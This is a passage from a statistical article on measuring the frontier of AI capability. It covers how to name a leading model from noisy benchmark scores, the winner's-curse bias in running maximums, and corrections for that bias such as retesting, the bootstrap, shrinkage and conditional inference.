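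Another common rule is to check whether the ranges overlap. Arena, the preference-ranking site formerly called LMArena, gives every model a unique rank by score and adds a "rank spread" from its best to its worst possible rank. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose ranges lie entirely above the model's own range. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above the model's lower limit. Among the ECI models available on 7 October 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro would both have a spread of 1 to 4, so they are tied.

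The same rule would also tie them with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored only 143.82 but has a range from 140.52 to 157.77. A model can thus share first place because its score is highly uncertain. The rule is also very demanding for a new leader. If two models have equally wide 90% ranges and independent errors, the ranges stop overlapping only when the probability of a real lead reaches about 99%.

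The table applies these rules to every model in the September data from o1-mini onwards. The 90% row is a rough calculation from the published ranges, assuming independent, bell-shaped errors.

| A new leader needs | Leaders, including o1-mini | Leader on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 13 | Claude Fable 5 |
| At least 1 point more | 10 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| At least 2 points more | 8 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
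| A 90% probability of leading | 7 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| A range entirely above the old leader's | 6 | GPT-5.4 Pro |

Every rule except the first keeps GPT-5 in the lead until Gemini 3 Pro. Under the 90% rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro both fall just short of the threshold, at about 88%, and a slightly different assumption about the errors could put them over it. The last rule gives a poor result for September, because it still has GPT-5.4 Pro in the lead even though Fable 5 scores almost four points higher and, on the same rough calculation, has a 94% chance of being better.

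These rules all have to name one leader, even when the data can't settle which model is ahead. Recent work on ranking language models allows the order to be left unresolved. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as resolved only if the interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero. With a 90% interval, this amounts to a 95% probability of leading. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) gives each model one of three verdicts, which for first place would be certainly first, certainly not first, or unresolved. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro would both be unresolved in October 2025. A model just below the record might also be unresolved, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which missed GPT-5.2 Pro's score by 0.09 points, but a rule that examines only new record holders would ignore it.

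A long series needs many such comparisons, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with each. If a test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a new leader, twelve independent tests of models that are no better would produce at least one false leader 46% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this with intervals designed to hold for all pairs of models at once. These intervals are wider, so they leave more of the order unresolved.

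For a capability forecast, it is best to let any higher score raise the running maximum and to apply the stricter test only when naming the leader. Holding the series at 150.00 until Gemini 3 Pro arrived would have understated it by 0.29 points, about a week of progress. The table can keep GPT-5 Pro as a record model and mark the lead as unresolved. Near-ties also have little effect on the trend. Removing the three reasoning-model records set by less than a point (o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5) changes the slope of a straight-line fit from 14.2 to 14.1 points a year.

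## Why the highest noisy score overstates the frontier

If any higher score can raise the running maximum, a score that is high only by luck can raise it too, so the measured frontier tends to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much. The average excess is simplest to calculate when all the models are equally good.

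### Equally good models

Suppose that k models all have the same true capability θ. Model i scores y_i = θ + e_i, where the errors e_i are independent, average zero and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s. The model with the largest error then gets the highest score, and

average highest score = θ + c_k × s,

where c_k is the average of the largest of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

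For two models, c_k can be calculated by hand. The larger of e₁ and e₂ equals e₁ + max(0, e₂ − e₁). The first term averages zero. The difference e₂ − e₁ has a standard deviation of s√2, and the positive part of a normal variable with mean zero averages its standard deviation divided by √(2π). The larger error therefore averages s√2/√(2π) = s/√π, or about 0.56s. Larger values of k need a computer, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values up to k = 200.

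| Equally good models | c_k | Excess if s = 1.8 ECI points | Days of progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.9 | 48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 72 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.4 | 88 |

The value of 1.8 is about the standard deviation of the noise in GPT-5.5 Pro's score. The score's 90% range is 5.93 points wide, and dividing that by 3.29, the number of standard deviations the 90% range of a normal distribution spans, gives 1.8.

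The excess grows more and more slowly as the number of models increases. For 200 equally good models, c_k is 2.75, less than 1.5 times its value for 20. But the excess is proportional to s, so halving the noise halves the excess for any number of models.

Real scores share some of their error. If Epoch AI misjudges one benchmark's difficulty, the scores of all the models tested on it tend to move in the same direction. An error common to every model can make the maximum too high or too low, but it doesn't change which model scores highest, so it adds nothing to the average excess. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average excess falls to c_k × s√(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, that is 71% of the figures in the table.

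Scores often share error because the models answer the same questions. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives an exact result for such cases that splits the excess in the highest score into a small premium for each step of the test.

### Why a lucky score stays

Suppose that ten equally good models come out one a month, each with an s of 1.8 points. The running maximum after n releases is the highest of n scores, so on average it rises by 2.8 points between the first release and the tenth, although capability has not improved. The nth model has a 1 in n chance of setting a record, so the series will contain about three records on average, counting the first model.

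A lucky score stays in the series until a later model beats it. If true capability rises 14 points a year, it takes 78 days to catch up with a score that is three points too high, although another lucky score may replace that score sooner.

Real progress keeps this bias from growing forever. Once newer models are well ahead of a group of old ones, even a very lucky old score is too low to affect the maximum, so only models within a few points of the top add to the bias.

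### When one model is better

Suppose that model A is truly better than model B by d points. The highest score equals A's score plus max(0, B's score − A's score). A's score is right on average, so the excess is the average of the second term. The difference inside it averages −d and has a standard deviation of r, which gives

excess = r·φ(d/r) − d·Φ(−d/r).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, so Φ(−d/r) is the chance that the weaker model scores higher. If the two scores have standard deviations s_A and s_B and their errors have correlation ρ, then r = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B).

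In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, Claude Fable 5 has 162.48 points and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.71. Dividing the widths of their 90% ranges by 3.29 gives standard deviations of 1.95 and 1.80. Both ranges are close to symmetric, so a normal curve is a reasonable approximation. With independent errors, r is 2.66. If the true gap equals the observed gap of 0.77 points, d/r is 0.29 and

excess = 2.66 × 0.383 − 0.77 × 0.386 = 0.72 points.

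That is 19 days of progress at 14 points a year. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, r falls to 1.88 and the excess to 0.43 points, or 11 days. These figures are calculated from the published ranges and are not Epoch's own estimates.

The observed gap is also a poor guide to the true one. Two equally good models with independent errors of this size would differ by 2.1 points on average, so the true gap could easily be zero, or several points. The excess depends heavily on which it is:

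| True gap | Excess, independent errors | Excess, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 points (28 days) | 0.75 points (20 days) |
| 0.77 | 0.72 points (19 days) | 0.43 points (11 days) |
| 2 | 0.35 points (9 days) | 0.14 points (4 days) |
| 4 | 0.08 points (2 days) | 0.01 points (less than a day) |

Comparing only two models understates the overstatement, because Claude Opus 5 (161.59) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.06) were also within 1.5 points of Fable 5 by 1 September. If the observed gaps among the four models are the true gaps and the errors are independent, the highest score will overstate the frontier by about 1.2 points on average, or about a month of progress. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average falls to about 0.7 points.

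These figures all compare the highest score with the true frontier, which is the comparison a forecaster of thresholds needs. The leading model's score exceeds that model's own true capability by more, because the leader may not be the best model. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for any number of options. The winner's true value can never be higher than the best option's, so the winner's score exceeds its own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the best option's. For two models, the winner's score exceeds its own true value by r·φ(d/r), which is 1.0 point for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, compared with 0.7 points above the true frontier.

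This overestimate shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) simulated three options with equally spaced true values and an error standard deviation of 1. The winner's average overestimate was 0.85 with no spacing, 0.54 with a spacing of 1, and 0.21 with a spacing of 2. A lead of one standard deviation therefore removes only about a third of the overestimate. A mistake in their original simulation had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

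### Evidence from public challenges

Machine-learning researchers usually take the best published score on a benchmark as the state of the art. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, treat that score as a sample maximum, the highest of many noisy estimates. They begin with programs that try to predict coin flips. Each program has a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right. If 1,000 programs try independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one will do so, though none has any skill.

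Their main example has 1,000 classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) and a test of 3,000 cases. The best true accuracy is always 90%. They then varied whether the classifiers were equally good and whether their answers were independent:

| Classifiers | Average top score | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 91.73% | 1.73 points |
| Equally good, dependent | 91.40% | 1.40 points |
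| Unequal, independent | 91.30% | 1.30 points |
| Unequal, dependent | 91.01% | 1.01 points |

In the unequal cases, true accuracy ranged in even steps from 87.5% to 90%. In the dependent cases, the classifiers tended to get the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.36 between any two equally good classifiers. Møllersen and Holsbø based that figure on the similarity of leading image-recognition models. Dependence lowered the average excess but made the top score more variable, so a very high top score was almost as likely as with independent classifiers.

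A larger test reduces the excess in the highest score much more than having fewer classifiers does. With equal, independent classifiers and 3,000 test cases, cutting the number of classifiers from 1,000 to 100 lowered the excess from 1.73 points to 1.35. Keeping all 1,000 classifiers but using 10,000 test cases lowered it to 0.96.

The bias can also hide real progress. A new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05% would be clearly better than all 1,000 equal rivals but have only a 10% chance of beating their average top score. In an AI capability series, a better model could fail to set a record because luck had raised an older model's score.

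Møllersen and Holsbø then applied their method to three public challenges. In one, 3,498 teams predicted obesity risk, and the winner got 91.16% of 13,840 test cases right. If every team's score were its true accuracy, repeats of the challenge would produce an average top score of 91.59%. The real top score was lower, which suggests that luck had inflated the highest scores. They therefore capped the teams' assumed true accuracies and lowered the cap until the simulated top score matched the real one. The final cap was 90.62%, which 1,134 teams had exceeded.

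In a challenge to diagnose diseased cassava leaves, Møllersen and Holsbø's method left the winner's score of 91.32% unchanged because it was so far ahead of the next team's 90.43%. In a skin-cancer challenge, the method lowered the estimate from 0.949 to 0.898 on a scale that measures how often a classifier ranks a cancer above a harmless mark. Less than 2% of the images showed cancer, which made the scores very noisy. Møllersen and Holsbø acknowledge that this correction is too large because their method assumes the classifiers are independent.

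AI capability series usually have only a handful of models near the top, so the highest score should be less inflated than in a crowded challenge. But the size of the lead still matters, as it did in the challenges. OpenAI's o1 was six ECI points ahead of every earlier model when it came out, so its lead, like the cassava winner's, probably owed little to luck. Fable 5's lead of 0.77 points is much more like the winner's lead in the obesity challenge.

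### Selection before a score is published

The number of models in a table can understate how many scores the record was selected from. A tester or developer may already have chosen the best of several settings, and the developer may have chosen the best of several private variants. The forecaster then takes the highest score among developers on each date, and the running maximum keeps the highest score from all dates so far.

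Suppose four developers each test five variants of a model at three settings and publish only their best score. The four published scores are then selected from 60. If all 60 variant-setting combinations are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the highest score will be 4.6 points too high on average. An estimate based on only the four published scores would put the excess at 2.1 points. Real variants and settings differ in quality and share errors, so the true excess would be smaller, but the number of published scores would still be a misleading basis for estimating it.

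The choice of setting matters in an index such as the ECI because Epoch AI keeps the best result on each benchmark separately. If a model has two equally good settings with independent errors of two points, taking the better result adds 1.1 points on average to its score on every benchmark. Averaging over more benchmarks reduces the random scatter but does not remove the 1.1 points. Newer models may gain more, because a reasoning model may have several effort settings where an older model had only one. If every model gained the same amount, the benchmarks would only look slightly easier. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias when testers use benchmark questions to choose a prompt and then report its score on those questions.

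The best evidence on private variants comes from Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some developers test several variants anonymously and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March 2025.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much ratings could differ by luck alone. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If that is a 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points and two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With that standard deviation, the highest rating among 27 identical copies would be about 22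 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their reported results are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20 variants.

Choosing the best-scoring variant is partly legitimate when the variants really differ, because the developer then tends to release a better model. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of s. The best of k variants then scores c_k × √(τ² + s²) above the average variant, and luck accounts for s² / (τ² + s²) of that lead. If both standard deviations are 11 points, the best of 27 variants scores about 31 points above average. Half of that lead would remain on a new test, and the other half is luck.

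### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Repeating a test reduces only the errors that change from run to run. If one run of a model has a random error of four percentage points, the average of 16 independent runs has an error of one point. But if the model saw some of the questions in training, which is called contamination, and this added five points to its score, the average will still include those five points. The smaller error range may even mislead the forecaster by making the inflated score look very reliable.

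Tuning to the test causes a similar error even when no questions have leaked. If a developer trains a model on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, the score can rise more than the general ability it is supposed to measure. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made to resemble Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its gains on other tasks were limited.

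The particular questions on a test can also favour one model by chance. If a model could answer 80% of all questions of a given kind, its score on a test of 100 such questions would have a standard error of four points, just from the luck of which questions were chosen. Rerunning the same questions does not remove this error. Adding more questions would reduce it, and so would combining several benchmarks, provided the same luck does not affect them all.

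Selection makes these errors worse when they differ between developers. If two models are equally capable and one has a contaminated score, the contaminated one will usually set the record. An error that affects every model equally distorts the ranking less. Møllersen and Holsbø describe an experiment in which other researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks. Accuracy dropped by around 10%, but the best methods stayed in the same order. A running maximum built on the old tests would have had the right record models but overstated their scores.

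### When the bias changes the slope

A constant excess raises every point by the same amount, so the trend keeps its slope but the series crosses every threshold early. On a trend of 14 points a year, an excess of 0.7 points brings each crossing forward by about 18 days, however far away the threshold is.

An excess that grows over time harms long forecasts more than a constant one. If the excess rises by one point over two years, a true trend of 14 points a year looks like 14.5. For a threshold 28 points away, the steeper slope alone makes the forecast date 25 days too early, and the error grows with the distance to the threshold.

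The excess can grow when contenders come out more often. Suppose a new contender comes out every month, each 1.17 points better than the last, so the frontier rises by 14 points a year. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the excess on release days settles at about 0.7 points. If contenders then come out twice a month, each half as far ahead of the last, the frontier rises at the same speed but the excess climbs to about 1.2 points. If that change happens within a year, the measured gain for the year is 14.5 points instead of 14.

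Noisier tests have a similar effect. With monthly contenders and a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, the excess is about 0.2 points, so raising the standard deviation to 1.8 also adds about half a point. Noise could increase this way if the leading models approach the top of the available benchmarks, where a score measures capability less precisely, as *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates. If harder tests arrive in time, the noise may fall, which would make the measured slope too low.

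The ECI has had both changes. GPT-4's 90% range is 9.3 points wide, and the ranges of most record models in 2024 are more than five. The range for o1 is only 2.8 points wide, but by Fable 5 the width is back up to 6.4. The number of close rivals has changed too. A rough calculation from the published scores and ranges, assuming independent errors and taking the observed gaps as true, gives these values for the excess:

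| Date | Models near the top | Approximate excess |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, within 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 17 December 2024 | o1, six points ahead | almost zero |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, within 1.5 points | 1.2 points |

The wide ranges of the older models can therefore make a trend that starts with them look too flat. Between the first two dates, the running maximum rose by 16.2 points, while on these figures the true frontier rose by about 17.9. From o1 to September 2026, the bias instead adds about 0.7 points a year to the measured rise. Over the whole period the two effects largely cancel, and the measured rise is too low by only about 0.2 points a year.

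These estimates are probably too large, because part of each range comes from uncertainty about the scale, which moves models with similar scores together. That uncertainty can make the whole trend too steep or too shallow, but it hardly changes the gaps between those models.

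## Correcting the upward bias

The most reliable way to remove this bias is to test the apparent winner again and use only the new score. The forecaster chose the winner before seeing the new score, so that score is as likely to be too low as too high. Averaging it with the first score, which the forecaster picked because it was high, would keep half of the bias.

### Retesting the apparent winner

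A retest requires access to the model and, ideally, new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The forecaster then follows three steps:

1. Name the apparent winner from the first scores, and don't change that choice later.
2. Test it on the new questions with the same prompts, tools and marking.
3. Enter the new score in the series, even if it is lower, and keep the first score in a separate column.

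The first step matters because a forecaster who retests several close rivals and takes the highest new score brings the bias back.

Rerunning the model on the old questions is cheaper than testing it on new ones, but this removes only the luck that varies between runs. It doesn't correct for contamination or for a set of questions that happened to suit the model. New questions may also have leaked into the training data if they come from a public source. Questions written after the model's release avoid leaks, but they don't correct for training on very similar tasks.

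A retest measures the chosen model, which may not be the best one. If we assume, as before, that the errors of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the September 2026 table are independent and that the true gap is the observed 0.77 points, the weaker model scores higher 39% of the time. The chosen model's retest score is therefore 0.3 points below the true frontier on average, while the original highest score is 0.7 points above it.

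If nobody can write new questions, the forecaster can choose the winner on half of the existing ones and report its score on the other half. This method is called sample splitting, and *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews it along with several others. The reported score is less precise, because halving the number of questions raises the standard error by about 40%.

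Zhang and colleagues compared ways of reporting a score after a search for good prompts. They ran two search methods on eleven open-weight models, using four search budgets and mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. After each search, they froze a shortlist of prompts and used separate questions for the final score. Their own method, SIREN, splits those questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set a weight for every prompt on the shortlist and the other half to calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores.

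The table gives the average difference from their reference value, in percentage points:

| Subject and search method | Highest score on all questions | Winner chosen on one half, scored on the other, repeatedly | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

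These results make SIREN look better than it is, because its own weighting rule defines the reference value. With the settings used here, that rule weights prompts almost equally. Two prompts that score 35% and 30%, for example, get weights of 51% and 49%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and part of the 3.06 points is the best prompt's real advantage over the average one.

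The gap between the first two columns is a better measure of luck, since both methods pick a single winner. It is 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows. This is still a slight overestimate, because choosing on half of the questions sometimes picks a worse prompt.

### Estimating the bias from item-level results

A forecaster who has every model's result on every question can estimate the bias without running any model again. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this with a bootstrap, which imitates new tests by drawing repeated samples from the old one. For a test of N questions, the steps are:

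1. Draw m questions at random, allowing repeats, where m is N to the power 0.9. For 500 questions, m is 268.
2. Rank all the models on this sample.
3. Take the winner's score on the sample and subtract its score on the full test.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a smaller test is noisier than the full one.

If the average difference is 1.5 points with 268 of 500 questions, the correction is 1.5 × 0.73, or 1.1 points. For a running maximum, the forecaster repeats the whole calculation for each date, using only the models released by then.

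Xu and colleagues had results for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, many of them models in special scaffolds. Two entries tied for first with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. The largest correction across 14 benchmarks was 3.86 points, on a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks.

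In a test that ranked models on half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, it reduced the average overestimate of the top model's score from 1.41 points to 0.21. The method works less well when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise, and it may then correct too much. It doesn't address contamination, selective reporting or luck in the models' individual answers. It suits a series built on one benchmark better than the ECI, which Epoch fits to whole-benchmark averages.

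### Shrinkage

Shrinkage needs only a score, its error and an expectation based on comparable models. It pulls a noisy score a long way toward the expectation and leaves a precise one almost unchanged. The formula is

estimate = m + v / (v + s²) × (y − m),

where y is the score, s² its error variance, m the average true value expected for comparable models, and v the variance of their true values. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, estimate v by subtracting the average s² from the variance of the observed scores, since noise accounts for part of that variance.

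Suppose that comparable models average 160 points, that their scores have a variance of 8, and that the average s² is 4. Then v is 8 − 4 = 4. Model X scores 164 with a standard error of 2, and model Y scores 163.5 with a standard error of 1:

- X: 160 + 4/(4 + 4) × 4 = 162.0
- Y: 160 + 4/(4 + 1) × 3.5 = 162.8

Y is probably the better model, even though X scored higher. The running maximum becomes 162.8 instead of 164. If m and v are right, picking the highest estimate doesn't bias the chosen model's value upward, because each estimate already accounts for how often luck produces such a score.

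Hull and Kolesár applied shrinkage to estimates of how much 172 grade groups in North Carolina elementary schools raised pupils' test scores. They estimated that it reduced average squared error by 24%. That is a substantial gain for a one-line formula, but AI models released months apart are harder to compare than schools in one district.

Choosing m is the hard part for a capability series. An average of older models' scores is too low because the frontier has moved since their release. A forecaster could instead use the trend, which stood at about 162.0 when Fable 5 came out. With v again set to 4, Fable 5's score of 162.48 shrinks only to 162.2. But this m is probably too high, because the trend runs through other record scores, which luck has also raised. The bias may therefore be larger than this correction suggests. A better m would come from retested scores, or from the scores of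 all the main developers' flagship models, not just the record holders.

#### Why the ECI's prior provides no such pull

The published ECI scores do not include shrinkage, although Epoch AI estimates them with a Bayesian model. The fit starts from a flat prior, which treats all capabilities across a very wide range as equally plausible. It also ignores a model's release date, developer and computing power, so it does not pull a new model's score towards those of its rivals.

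A flat prior acts like a very large v in the shrinkage formula. A prior with a standard deviation of 100 ECI points would give Fable 5's score a weight of 0.9996. If m were 2.5 points below that score, the formula would lower the score by about a thousandth of a point. Bayesian estimation alone therefore does not correct the winner's curse. A forecaster who reruns the fit could replace the flat prior with one centred on the level expected at each model's release date, but would have to defend that expectation.

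#### When the leader is a real breakthrough

Shrinkage treats every surprising score as partly luck, so it understates a model that really is far ahead. In the example above, suppose a new model's true capability is 168 and its score has a standard error of 2. The score averages 168, but the shrunk estimate averages 164. At 14 points a year, this error amounts to more than three months of progress, and it occurs when a warning matters most.

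Hull and Kolesár show that shrinkage increases a model's expected squared error exactly when the model's true value differs from m by more than √(2 + s²/v) standard deviations of the true values. With s² and v both at 4, the limit is 1.73 standard deviations, or about 3.5 points.

Shrinkage reduces the average error across all units if the true outliers do not have larger errors than the rest. Frontier models may well break this condition, because they often have the widest error ranges. In that case, the forecaster should let v depend on the size of the error, or use a prior with heavier tails, which shrinks extreme scores less.

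The best way to keep shrinkage from erasing a real breakthrough is to measure the model's score precisely. OpenAI's o1 scored six points above the previous record, with a standard error of only about 0.85. Shrinking its score toward that record with a v of 4 would have removed only 0.9 of those six points. The forecaster should publish the original and shrunk scores together and retest any model for which they differ by more than a point or two.

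### Taking the maximum in each posterior draw

A forecaster who reruns Epoch AI's fit can take each of its thousands of draws and find the highest capability among models released by a given date. The 5th and 95th percentiles of those maxima then give a range for the frontier that includes the uncertainty about which model leads. Here are four invented draws for two models:

| Draw | Model A | Model B | Maximum |
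|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | 162 | 162 |
| 2 | 164 | 161 | 164 |
| 3 | 162 | 163 | 163 |
| 4 | 163 | 160 | 163 |
| Average | 162.5 | 161.5 | 163.0 |

Model A has the higher average but leads in only two of the four draws. To estimate when the frontier crosses a threshold, the forecaster records the first date each draw's maximum passes it and reports the spread of those dates. GPT-5 is an anchor fixed at 150 in every draw, so no draw can put the frontier below 150 from 7 August 2025 onward.

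Averaging the maxima does not correct for the winner's curse. In every draw the maximum is at least as high as each model's value, so its average is at least as high as the best model's average. In the table, the average of the maxima is 163.0, while the best model's average is 162.5. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, with independent errors, the average of the maxima would be 163.2, 0.7 points above Fable 5's score.

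The highest score already tends to overstate the frontier. If the true gap between the two models is 0.77 points, the highest score is too high by 0.7 points on average, and the average of the maxima is too high by 1.1. The forecaster should therefore use draws from a flat prior for the range and for each model's chance of leading, but not for the central estimate. With a well-chosen prior that shrinks the capabilities, the average of the maxima is the right estimate of the frontier, because the prior already accounts for lucky scores.

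### Allowing for the selection itself

Another approach is to find the true capability that would make the winner's score unsurprising, given that the model won. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops estimates and intervals of this kind. If the errors are independent and normal, the method needs the winner's score, its standard error and the runner-up's score. The winner's score must be above the runner-up's, so the forecaster treats it as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score.

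The central estimate is the true value that would make the observed score the median of that cut-off curve. It is as likely to be too high as too low. Statisticians use this standard because they cannot make the estimate exactly right on average. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves that no such estimate exists for a normally distributed result that has passed a cutoff, if the estimate uses only the data that decided whether the result passed.

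Fable 5's score is 162.48, with a standard error of 1.95, and the cutoff is GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71. The corrected central estimate is 159.6, almost three points below the score. The 90% interval runs from 147.6 to 165.1, a width of 17.5 points, compared with 6.4 for the ordinary interval. A narrow win is weak evidence of high capability, because a much worse model that passed the cutoff would probably also have passed it narrowly. The cutoff makes practically no difference for o1, whose lead was about seven times its standard error.

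A simulation by Neufeld and colleagues supports accepting such wide intervals. One candidate had a true value of 4, all the others had 0, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary 90% intervals for the winner contained its true value 85% of the time overall, but never when the wrong candidate had won. Widening the intervals to allow for the number of candidates raised coverage to 98% overall, but only to 81% after a wrong choice. Intervals that condition on the selection have the stated 90% coverage in both cases.

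Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid that combines conditional intervals with intervals that hold for all candidates at once. Its coverage is guaranteed only on average over the possible winners. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) presents the hybrid as a solution to the "exploding interval problem". A small drawback is that the hybrid never quite returns to the ordinary interval, even when the winner is far ahead (*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, 2024). *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to every row of a ranking, which is useful if a forecaster also tracks companies that are behind.

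Neufeld and colleagues describe a gentler alternative, data thinning, for cases where each model has only one score. For each model's score y, the forecaster draws a random number w from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the score's error, then makes two copies, y + w and y − w. If the stated error is right, the errors in the two copies are independent, so the forecaster can use one copy to choose the top model and the other to measure it. Each copy has twice the error variance of the original score.

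Repeating this many times and averaging the results removes the randomness of the added noise. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the average is 161.2, which is 1.3 points below the highest score. This is probably somewhat too low an estimate of the frontier, because the added noise makes it harder to pick the better model.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that announces a new record only when the improvement is large enough, to stop competitors from learning about the hidden answers through small changes in their scores. Otherwise, a competitor could submit many sets of random answers, keep those that beat chance, and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers would score well on the leaderboard's questions but no better than chance on any others.

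In the simplest version, the organiser sets a margin. A submission that beats the record by more than the margin becomes the new record, with its score rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old record again. Another version needs no fixed margin and uses the results on each question instead. The new entry must lead by more than

(standard deviation of the question-by-question differences) / √n,

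where n is the number of questions. Suppose that two models take the same 500 questions and disagree on 60 of them. If the new model is right on 36 of those and the old one on 24, the new model leads by 2.4 percentage points. The required lead is about 1.5 points, so the record changes. With a split of 33 to 27, the lead is only 1.2 points and the old record stays.

In a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions, the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, and it held up much better in a simulated attack with random answers. Its protection weakens if one competitor can use many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who tests many private variants under different names creates the same problem.

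Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder could also track scientific progress on public datasets, but it is a weak correction for a capability series. It rejects small improvements but does not lower a lucky score that clears the margin. Without rounding, its record is never more than one margin below the highest score, so a one-point margin can remove at most one point of bias. If ten equally good models each have a standard error of 1.8 points, the highest score exceeds their true score by an average of 2.8 points, and at least 1.8 points of that would remain. The margin can also leave out up to a point of real progress. The Ladder is more useful to benchmark operators, because they control what developers see.

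### Averaging the top few models

A forecaster who has only the scores can average the top few instead of taking the maximum. In the September table, the four highest scores are 162.48, 161.71, 161.59 and 161.06, which average 161.71. A lucky score affects this average only a quarter as much as it affects the maximum, so the series is steadier.

Averaging the top few models' scores leaves much of the bias, because luck also helps models reach the top few. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, the five highest-ranked models' scores were too high by 1.41, 0.80, 0.66, 0.98 and 0.96 points. Their average was 0.96 points too high, about two-thirds of the top model's 1.41.

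The average also estimates something different from the frontier, the capability of a small group of leading models. If a new contender comes out every month and each is 1.17 points better than the last, the true average of the top five is 2.3 points below the frontier and passes every threshold two months after the first model does. That makes it the wrong main series for someone worried about the first dangerous model, but a better fit for questions about when several models will have a capability. Even then, the forecaster should limit each company to one model, because a standard version and a Pro version could otherwise fill two of the five places.

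### Choosing a correction

A retest on new questions is better than any calculation, if the forecaster can arrange one. Otherwise the choice depends on the data:

| Data available | Main correction | Useful check | What remains uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on each question | Bootstrap | Choose the winner on half of the questions and score it on the rest | Contamination and tuning to the test |
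| Repeated runs | Choose the winner on some runs and report the others | Retest on a small set of new questions | Luck in the choice of questions, and contamination |
| Scores with published error ranges | Shrinkage, with m and v stated | Data thinning, and shrinkage with v halved and doubled | Errors the models share, and a wrong choice of m |
| Bare scores | None that is reliable | Average of the top few models | Most of the bias |

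The forecaster should apply only one of the main corrections to a given score, because shrinking a score that the bootstrap has already lowered would subtract some of the same luck twice. The published table should keep the uncorrected series so readers can see how much of a change comes from the method.

If scores are reported without standard errors, the forecaster can still show how much the bias might matter by assuming a range for the error. If two leading models are equally good and their errors are independent, a standard error of 1 to 2 points would make the series cross a threshold about 15 to 29 days early.

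## Fitting a trend to the series

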